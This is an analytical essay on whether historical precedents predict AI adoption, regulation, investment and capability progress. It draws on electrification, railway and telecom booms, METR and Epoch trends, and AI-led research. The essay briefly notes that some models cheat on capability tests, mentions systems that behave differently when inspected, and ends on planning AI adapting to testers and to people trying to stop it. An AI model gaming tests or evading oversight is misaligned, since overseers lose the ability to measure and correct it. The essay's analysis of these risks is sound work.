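Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the spread in the economists' forecasts came from each kind of doubt. They used variance, a standard measure of spread. The variance of growth is the average variance within each scenario plus the variance between the scenarios' averages. Each of these can come from individual economists being unsure or from economists disagreeing with each other. For growth in 2025–2029, the shares were:

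| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the economy grows in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounts for 16.4 percent of the total, and nearly all of it is about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. This seems to contradict the economist Tom Cunningham, who concluded in 2025 that people disagree about the AI, not the economics.

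The economists disagreed about AI, despite the 0.3 percent figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60 percent. But they didn't think the speed of AI progress would affect growth much. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth. Their growth forecasts will differ by only 0.13 points. If they both thought it would add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by 2.6 points. The 0.3 percent figure therefore depends on the economists' shared belief that the economy absorbs new technology slowly.

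The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because the survey asked for full ranges only for rapid progress and for people's actual expectations. Some disagreement about AI is therefore counted in the 16.1 percent. The median growth forecasts for those two scenarios were 2.0 and 2.6 percent, so combining them probably accounts for no more than about two of the 16.1 points. Karger and colleagues add that people may have imagined different things when they read "rapid", which would also make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics.

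Cunningham compared AI insiders with economists, while these percentages describe only economists, so both findings could be true. The growth forecasts still count somewhat against his view. If the two groups disagreed only about AI's abilities, their forecasts should be closer when both assume the same abilities. Instead, the gap between economists and AI specialists in 2045–2049 grows from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points when both assume rapid progress. However, the scenario specifies only what AI can do in 2030, and the specialists may expect it to improve much more in the following 15 years. That matters less for 2025–2029, but the gap still grows from zero to 0.4 points.

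The sample limits how well these results generalize. Only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average, and the most extreme technologists may not have been among them. The survey displayed historical data prominently next to the questions, which may have pulled forecasts toward the past.

In February 2026 the institute's regular expert panel gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than people in the main survey did, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts. This rough comparison suggests that greater confidence in AI's abilities did little to weaken people's trust in the precedents for adoption.

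## How well do precedents predict the adoption and regulation of AI?

Precedents have predicted AI adoption fairly well so far, if adoption is measured by how much work has been reorganised rather than by how many people have tried a chatbot. They are much less useful for predicting regulation, because lawmakers have taken from a few months to several decades to respond to earlier technologies.

### How new technologies spread

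The share of people or firms using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Hall and Khan (2003) describe one explanation, in which people learn about a technology from neighbours who already have it. In the early years there are few neighbours to learn from, and towards the end there are few people left to learn. The simplest version is:

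x′ = b × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the share that has adopted, x′ is how fast that share is growing, and b measures how easily the technology passes from one user to the next. On this curve the odds of adoption, x / (1 − x), grow by the same percentage every year, so we can compare technologies at different stages.

The table applies this to five technologies in the United States. The factory figures come from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the household figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010), and the smartphone figures from Pew Research Center surveys. The AI figures come from the Census Bureau's survey of firms, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports them.

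| Technology | Share at start | Share at end | Growth in odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors (share of factory machine power) | under 5% (1899) | 78% (1929) | at least 15% |
| Computers in homes | 8.2% (1984) | 61.8% (2003) | 16% |
| Internet in homes | 18.0% (1997) | 68.7% (2009) | 21% |
| Smartphones among adults | 35% (2011) | 81% (2019) | 30% |
| AI in firms | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) | 46% |

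By this measure, AI is spreading through firms faster than any of the other four technologies did over the periods shown, even though 22 percent sounds low. But the record covers only eight months, and rounding alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 33 to 60 percent. The internet's odds also grew fast at first, by 47 percent a year from 1997 to 2001, but then by only 10 percent a year until 2009.

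Forecasters also can't tell much from the early part of an S-curve about where it will level off. In the formula, everyone adopts in the end, but a technology that stops at 40 percent of firms can look much the same in its first few years.

### Why electric factories took decades

People who expect AI to change work slowly often cite the electrification of factories, as Narayanan does in his slides. Devine describes how it happened. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. When electricity arrived in the 1880s, owners mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine and removed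 the shafts.

The early changes saved fuel, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Owners gained much more when they could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Many reported 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

Even so, factories were slow to adopt electric motors. In 1899 the motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half (David, 1990). *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the delay mainly to the old factories, which still worked and so were not worth replacing. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914. In the 1920s, when firms were building new plants anyway, manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used rose by more than 5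 percent a year, compared with less than 1 percent a year over the previous three decades. David and Wright credit both electricity and the end of mass immigration, which had made labour much more expensive and pushed firms to use it better.

Ignorance explains little of this delay. According to Devine, most observers by 1904 expected individual motors to take over for nearly all large tools, yet one shoe factory in Maine was still using its old drive shafts in 1962. So the model in which people learn from their neighbours produces the right shape of curve here, but such learning probably didn't cause it.

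The delay came from old buildings and the reorganisation of work, and only the reorganisation clearly applies to AI. Office workers already have computers and internet connections, so an employer can start using a chatbot without replacing anything, though old databases and software may slow some firms as the shafts did. But someone still has to work out which jobs to change. Without the delay from buildings, the electrification precedent predicts that firms will start using AI quickly and reorganise slowly.

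The personal computer gives a rough idea of how slowly AI might raise productivity growth. IBM launched its PC in 1981, and American productivity growth picked up in about 1995, 14 years later. The same delay after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 would end in 2036. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, thinks electrification is a good example but says the computer boom, which ended disappointingly early, deserves equal weight. A forecaster who looks only at electrification may predict the delay correctly but overestimate the productivity gain that follows.

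### What counts as adoption

The figures that show the fastest AI adoption count everyone who uses a chatbot, however little. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI* reports that the last 200 million arrived in about 60 days.

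Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer 20 percent after three. But an early PC buyer had to spend thousands of dollars, while a ChatGPT user only had to open a web page, so a popular website or phone app would be a fairer precedent.

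Many of these people use AI only lightly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts adoption at 62 percent in May 2026, but only a quarter of users report using it daily.

Estimates for workplaces vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at a firm that used some kind of AI. These figures can all be roughly right. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, adoption would be 0.9 percent when counted by firm and 56 percent when counted by worker.

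Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function, and the figure for manufacturing more than doubled when the question changed. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a jump in adoption that came mostly from the new wording. Also in November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old question to estimate that AI use at work had slipped to 11 percent of Americans, and described demand as surprisingly flimsy. Use has since risen on the new question, so the dip was a poor predictor of later adoption.

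Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a government study that found that in 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were.

Firms have reorganised much less of their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57 percent of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks. Only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it. The Japanese site @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent said it had not affected their productivity over the previous three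 years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86 percent of small firms used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Those firms had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme and are probably keener on AI than most, so their low rate of full integration is more informative than their high rate of use.

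AI adoption looks faster than any precedent if we count chatbot users, but more like the early internet if we count firms. If we count reorganised work, it looks like the stage of electrification when factory owners had bought an electric motor but kept the shafts that carried power to their machines.

The share of working hours is the most useful measure for the question about office work in 2036. It is also the closest match to the electricity figures, which count power rather than factories with a motor. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, estimates that AI assisted between 1 and 7 percent of American work hours in late 2024. If the true figure was 4 percent and its odds grow as fast as those of electric motors did, AI will assist about 18 percent of work hours by the end of 2036. If they grow as fast as those of smartphones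 did, it will assist about 48 percent.

Neither figure reaches "most", and a "yes" requires more than assistance. Both figures are shares of all work, and the share for computer work would be higher. Still, a forecaster who expects a "yes" by 2036 has to believe that AI will spread through working hours faster than smartphones spread through the population, or that assistance will turn into replacement unusually quickly.

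### Could the software do the adapting?

AI software could install itself into a firm's existing work and redesign the jobs, which no electric motor could do. For example, it might read the firm's documents, work out how the firm handles an invoice, connect to the accounts software and take over the steps one by one.

Early examples of this exist. The Russian trade site Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) describes Dots, an OpenAI agent that works through a computer and connected apps to prepare documents and write software. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 54 percent of the owners who used AI in the Goldman Sachs survey had it inside software such as their accounting package. Suppliers have added features through software updates for decades, however, so this mechanism is familiar. Only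 18 percent in the survey used agents, and a lack of technical expertise still held back rural firms.

Employees often start using AI before their managers do. Email and smartphones entered workplaces the same way, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. In the survey it describes, only 6 percent of small-business workers who used AI used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

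The adoption figures show no clear sign of the new mechanism so far. But the surveys would be slow to show it, because many were done before agents were widely available and few include a question about who or what did the reorganising.

A direct test would be to measure how long firms take to go from first using AI to having it complete whole processes. If firms that start with agents take much less time than similar firms that started with chatbots, the delay is shrinking. The reason could be that the later systems are better at the work itself. To test whether agents also speed up reorganisation, a large employer could give the same agents to all its departments and let the agents propose new job designs in a randomly chosen half. If that half reorganises no faster than the rest, the agents are not removing the old delay. If they are, spending on consultants and training per automated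 process should also fall, and small firms without technical staff should start to catch up with large ones.

Until such evidence appears, it seems best to keep using the adoption precedents, but with a faster rate, and to assign some probability to agents doing the adapting. The 18 and 48 percent figures become less informative as that probability increases.

### How long lawmakers take

The obvious precedents for AI regulation are other technologies that were expected to bring large benefits and could kill people. The table shows how long the US federal government took to regulate five of them.

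| Technology | First use or disaster | Federal safety rules | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Mass poisoning, 1937 | Safety evidence required before sale, 1938 | Under 1 year |
| Cars | First recorded pedestrian death, 1899 | National vehicle safety law, 1966 | 67 years |
| Aviation | First passenger death, 1908 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 18 years |
| Nuclear power | First electricity from a reactor, 1951 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Law came 5 years earlier |
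| Recombinant DNA | First gene-splicing experiments, 1973 | Guidelines for federally funded laboratories, 1976 | 3 years, and no statute |

An average of these would be meaningless, but the reasons they differ may be more useful. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. The cause was obvious, and a bill to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Similarly, in 1962 Congress tightened the law within a year of the news that the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. Senators had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959.

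Cars killed far more people, but one at a time, and the public mostly blamed drivers. States began to limit speeds and license drivers in the early 1900s, but the federal government did not regulate car design for decades. Aircraft makers and airlines wanted federal rules, partly because passengers and insurers did not trust flying. Nuclear power grew out of a weapons programme that the government already controlled. The molecular biologists who worked with recombinant DNA warned of its risks themselves. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, but the feared accidents did not happen and none passed.

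These explanations suggest that binding law comes quickly when someone has already drafted it and a disaster has an obvious culprit, or when the state controls the technology from the start. This is a guess that needs testing on other technologies, because there are only five cases and it is easy to find reasons for outcomes that are already known.

### AI law to late 2026

The European Union moved early, proposing the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The Act's first bans, on uses such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models that break the rules. But the National Law Review reports that an amending law has delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and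 August 2028.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and required them to disclose its use in decisions such as hiring. New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2027, according to the legal news service Mondaq. A similar law in California took effect in January 2026.

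In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Like the recombinant DNA guidelines, the accord relies on the cooperation of the people it applies to. But a laboratory that ignored those guidelines could lose its federal grants, while the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

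Europe's first binding AI rules came a little over two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and the first in the United States came after about three, if California's law counts. That is much faster than for cars or aircraft, and lawmakers acted without a disaster like the poisonings of 1937 to prompt them. But AI regulation can look fast or slow depending on the starting date, as adoption can. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, Europe's rules took more than 12 years.

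The postponed duties also fit the precedents. In 1969, American regulators first proposed requiring airbags or other automatic protection in cars. After many delays and reversals, front airbags became compulsory in all new cars in the 1998 model year. A delay of 12 to 16 months is unremarkable by comparison. Such delays mean that a forecaster should ask both when lawmakers will pass a rule and when regulators will start enforcing it.

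### When the product outruns the law

Perhaps AI differs because the product changes so much between drafting and enforcement. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations. When the last high-risk duties apply in August 2028, the original draft will be more than seven years old.

Rules for earlier technologies also stayed in force after the technology had changed. In 1865 the British Parliament, with heavy steam engines in mind, required someone to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle. The rule still applied when light petrol cars arrived, and Parliament did not exempt them until 1896. In 1986 Congress gave emails less protection from police searches once they were more than 180 days old, at a time when storage was expensive and few people kept messages that long. Years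 later, when people were keeping email indefinitely, the weaker protection applied to much of their private correspondence. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that police needed a warrant anyway.

Aviation had less of this problem because the 1926 act required the Commerce Department to set standards and certify aircraft, so officials could revise the details as metal airliners replaced fabric-covered biplanes. Laws that prohibit an outcome also keep working as technology changes. The Illinois ban on discrimination, for example, applies whether an employer uses a simple scoring program or an agent that interviews candidates.

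The gap between product and law therefore looks like a new quantity at most. AI may change faster than aircraft did, but lawmakers have met the same problem before and have partly solved it by letting agencies update the rules. (A system that behaves differently when inspected would be a separate problem, and one of human control.)

The AI Act offers a way to check this. It places extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. If the Commission keeps adjusting the threshold and the most dangerous models still fall below it, the remedy that worked for aviation does not work for AI, and the case for a new mechanism becomes much stronger.

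The precedents suggest that in 2036 governments will restrict particular uses of AI in office work, such as hiring and medical decisions, and leave most drafting, accounting and programming alone. Governments have seldom banned a tool that millions of people already used at work. This forecast is most likely to fail if people can clearly trace a disaster to an AI system. The drug laws show that Congress can act within months when a bill is ready, and legislators have already drafted many AI bills.

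## How well do precedents predict investment in AI and its progress?

Earlier building booms are a good guide to how the AI boom could go wrong but not to what it would leave behind, because chips lose value much faster than railways. The best predictor of the pace of AI progress has been its own recent trend, which experts have mostly underestimated. That trend could break if AI systems take over AI research. They already do a growing share of it, but nobody has yet shown that this makes progress much faster.

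### Railways, cables and data centres

By many measures, the British railway boom of the 1840s was the greatest technology mania in history, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). In 1847 investors spent £43.9 million on building railways, about 7.3 percent of Britain's gross domestic product (GDP). Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Charlotte Brontë's shares originally cost £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849.

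The railways found customers, and their revenue rose every year through the crash. Revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the length of railway in service grew 2.7 times. Revenue per mile had fallen by about a quarter by 1848 and didn't recover until 1856. Spending peaked two years after share prices did, because companies that had already spent a lot on a line would rather finish it and earn a little than abandon it.

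A precedent misled railway investors in the 1840s. A smaller railway boom in the 1830s had also ended in a fall in share prices, but its lines went on to make good profits. Odlyzko argues that this success encouraged people to expect the same again. By the 1840s, however, new lines increasingly had to compete with existing ones.

The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts the American railway boom of the 1870s at 2 to 3 percent of GDP, while Roberts, in *AI and the railway mania*, gives an eventual peak of 6 percent. Governments helped pay for the lines, and companies sold bonds in Europe. When a financial crisis led European investors to sell those bonds, the companies could not find enough buyers for new ones, and the panic of 1873 began a long depression. The network still more than doubled in length by 1890.

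In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to keep soaring. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the boom to changes in technology and regulation. Shares in communications equipment makers fell by 86 percent between March 2000 and September 2001, according to the Dallas Fed. The Deseret News reported in June 2001 that only 5 percent of the fibre in the ground was active.

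That 5 percent overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than adding extra fibre, so it makes sense to lay more than anyone needs yet. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that companies swapped and leased too much of each other's capacity, but did not build too much physical network.

| Boom | Peak yearly spending, share of GDP | Main sources of money | Life of the assets | What followed |
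|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 7.3% | Individual shareholders | Many decades | Share prices fell 64%; the lines stayed in use |
| US railways, 1870s | 2–3%, or 6% on another estimate | Bonds, shares, government aid | Many decades | Panic and depression; the network kept growing |
| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | Roughly 1% | Shares and about $1 trillion of debt | Decades for fibre, much less for electronics | Bankruptcies, then cheap capacity |
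| AI in the US | About 2% in 2026 | Company profits, increasingly debt | About five or six years for chips | Not yet known |

The AI figure is an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard, reported by Roeloffs (2026) in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*. By this measure, AI has overtaken the telecoms boom but not the British railways.

Most of the money comes from four companies. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their combined plans, which rose from a little over $640 billion in January to between $720 and $745 billion in July, and were between $720 and $740 billion in October. Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such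 as Amazon's warehouses.

Until recently the AI boom differed from the earlier ones because rich companies paid for it out of their profits. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) described a shift toward debt, and since then spending has nearly caught up with profits. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies took in $498 billion in cash from their operations and spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion left after this spending. In the third quarter only Microsoft had cash left after its investments, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

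The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, also warns about "circular financing" in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. For example, a chip maker buys a stake in an AI laboratory, which in turn commits to buying its chips. The chip maker's sales then depend partly on its own money, and trouble at one company can spread to the others.

### Is the revenue catching up?

The laboratories' revenue is growing very fast, but the figures are unaudited. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualized revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualized figures usually multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve, so they overstate a year's sales if growth stalls.

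Together these figures come to about $135 billion a year, while the four big companies are spending about $730 billion, or 5.4 times as much. In 1847 railway investors spent 5.2 times what the railways earned. The comparison is crude, since the four companies have other customers for their data centres and also use them for their own products. The bigger difference is that railway revenue grew by between 12 and 23 percent a year in the late 1840s, while OpenAI's more than tripled in less than a year, if the reports are right. If the laboratories can keep up anything like that pace for another two years, AI will have avoided the railways' problem of revenue falling far short of investment.

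### Which lessons apply to chips?

The tendency to build too much should carry over to AI, because it comes from competition rather than from what the companies are building. If a few winners will take most of the market, each company gains by building early, even if the industry ends up with more than customers will pay for. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models this competition and estimates that AI companies are investing about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The estimate depends on there being only a few winners. If many laboratories end up selling similar models, each has less to gain from building early, though the companies might not realise this until they have spent the money.

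Past investment booms had more mixed results than the BIS's examples suggest. The BIS lists canals, British railways, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom, all of which ended in recessions. It leaves out booms that paid off, such as the railways of the 1830s, and few people remember them.

Aldasoro and colleagues compared AI with six investment booms since the 1970s and found that economic growth averaged more than one percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. They thought the AI boom was fairly small by historical standards, at about 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025. TS Lombard's figure for 2026 is twice that, although it may not count the same things.

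Another familiar mechanism is that companies buy more computers when prices fall. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Doms used a Federal Reserve model based mainly on this mechanism to see how much of the 1990s boom it could explain. The model predicted that investment would grow by 24.4 percent a year from 1994 to 1998, close to the actual 25.2 percent. For 2001, it predicted a rise of 7.9 percent, but investment fell by 7.8 percent. The model missed the fall because it left out investors who expected too much and then changed their minds.

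What remains after a crash depends on how long the assets last. Willison (2025) quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who argues that data centres, unlike railways, are "short-lived, asset-intensive facilities". Doms gives a formula for what it costs to use a piece of equipment for a year:

UC = p × (i + δ − π)

Here p is the purchase price, i is the interest rate, δ is the share of value lost through ageing and π is the yearly change in the price of such equipment. Take an interest rate of 5 percent. If a railway loses 2 percent of its value a year through ageing and construction prices stay the same, £100 of railway has to earn £7 a year. If chips lose 10 percent through ageing and the price of equivalent chips falls by 20 percent a year, £100 of chips has to earn £35. (The numbers are invented, but the direction isn't in doubt.)

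Short-lived assets also leave less behind after a crash. Aldasoro and colleagues use the rule of thumb that equipment makes up three quarters of the cost of a data centre. If the equipment lasts five years and the building 25, a data centre loses 80 percent of its value after five idle years, while a railway built to last 50 years loses 10 percent. Buildings, power connections, knowledge and trained models would survive an AI crash, though the models need chips to run on.

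A glut of chips would be easier on the companies than a glut of fibre, because it would shrink by itself within a few years as the chips became obsolete. Unused fibre could lie in the ground for decades and keep prices low. A crash in 2028 need not stop employers using AI for office work in 2036, just as passengers kept using the railways after the railway crash. But most of the chips bought before the crash would be obsolete by then, so somebody would have to start buying again.

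### How far can a forecaster extend a trend?

An experience curve shows how the cost of a product falls as its makers gain experience. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as the price of solar panels did. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains a more general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. If C is cost, X is cumulative production and t is time, the two laws are:

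Wright: C = aX^(−b)

Moore: C = ae^(−gt)

The constants a, b and g differ between technologies. When cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, both laws predict the same costs. When production slows, only Wright's law predicts slower progress.

Researchers test these laws by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then and checking the forecast against what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy and colleagues, 2013) did this and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) repeats this conclusion, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, so agreement between them is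 only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used 53 technologies to work out how large the errors usually are. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. Let σ be the typical size of a shock, m the number of yearly changes in the record and τ the number of years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the typical error is:

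E = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster because the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year. The typical error ten years ahead is about 3.5σ with 40 years of data and about 7.7σ with two. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that carry over into the next year, which makes the errors larger.

So a steady trend is a fairly good precedent, but a short record makes it much less reliable. The test also covers only technologies that lasted long enough to leave a cost record.

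### AI's own trends

METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can do. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. This horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a later estimate of about four months, close to the 4.2 months that the UK AI Security Institute found for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The table extends each trend for two years from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026.

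| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | About 160 hours | 4 |
| 4 months | About 770 hours | 19 |
| 89 days | About 3,500 hours | 88 |

All three doubling times describe the same technology, but their forecasts for two years ahead range from a month's work to well over a year's. METR can't easily use newer models to tell which is right, because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and some models cheat on the tests.

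The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored 125.8. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Its September 2026 estimate is 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month.

Those figures imply a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024. Extending that pace from GPT-4's score would have given a forecast of about 154 for September 2026. That forecast would have been off by a little less than a year of progress at the new pace, which is reasonably accurate for a linear extrapolation. It is harder to tell whether time or spending drives the index, because spending has grown so steeply that both Moore's and Wright's laws could fit. Only a fall in investment would clearly distinguish them.

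### Experts have been too cautious about AI tests

In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four tests a year later. He reports in *AI Forecasting* (2022) that the median forecast for a set of competition mathematics problems was 12.7 percent, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. The forecasters also underestimated AI's score on a broad test of knowledge, but they slightly overestimated how well it would recognise images altered to fool it.

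The Forecasting Research Institute later compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament with results on four tests of AI. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of less than 10 percent, and experts about 25 percent. Even the experts were too cautious, as they were about the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

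A forecaster should probably correct for this when predicting the next test score, but correcting every other forecast by the same amount would be a mistake. AI companies train their systems to do well on tests, and people tend to write forecasting questions about tests that AI might soon pass. And as Narayanan stresses, high scores don't guarantee a useful product.

### What if AI does the research?

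Yudkowsky's fast takeoff and the *AI 2027* scenario both rely on a new mechanism, AI systems that improve their successors, and the laboratories report that this has begun. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to rate the work.

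OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

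AI has had little visible effect on the pace of its own progress so far. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index has risen at roughly the same rate since 2024.

However, we shouldn't expect a doubling yet even if the new mechanism is real. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and for free, and people spent all their time on the rest. The research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half of the work. The lack of a doubling so far is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when AI's share is much higher.

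A faster trend would not prove much by itself either. Epoch's index nearly doubled its pace in 2024, before AI led any noticeable share of the research, and more money, more chips or a better training method could speed it up again. A break from the precedents would mean more progress from the same inputs. For example, if the index rose by 30 points a year for two years, twice its recent pace, while spending on chips and researchers grew no faster than before, the increase would have no familiar explanation. The evidence for a break would be stronger if laboratories that hand over most of their research to AI pulled ahead of similar ones that don't.

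If AI led 80 percent of the research and did it as well as people, progress could, by the same arithmetic, be up to five times as fast. If the index still rose by only 15 points a year, something else, such as chips or time for experiments, would most likely be limiting progress, and forecasters could keep extending the old trend.

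## What changes when the technology can plan and act?

An AI system that plans can change its behaviour in response to the people who test it, regulate it or try to stop it, which no railway or electric motor ever did. This makes AI's abilities harder to measure and makes historical precedents a less reliable guide to whether people can control it. It weakens the precedents for investment much less.

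### Dams, bacteria and opponents

A strategic agent is something that chooses its actions based on how it expects others to respond. A chess player is one, and so is a shop that keeps its prices up because it expects a rival to match any cut. The definition doesn't require consciousness or feelings.

An engineer designing a dam doesn't know how high the river will rise, but building a lower dam won't make the river rise higher. She is uncertain about a passive process, so more flood records will help her predict it.

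Bacteria do respond to antibiotics. When doctors use one widely, the few bacteria that survive it multiply, and by the end of the 1940s penicillin no longer worked against many staphylococcus infections in hospitals. But bacteria have no foresight and adapt to the drugs they are exposed to, so a new antibiotic held in reserve will usually still work when doctors need it. Past cases of resistance also help somewhat in predicting the next one.

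An opponent that plans can anticipate a defence and respond before anyone has built it. Past records are less useful against such an opponent, because they show only how it responded to earlier defences.

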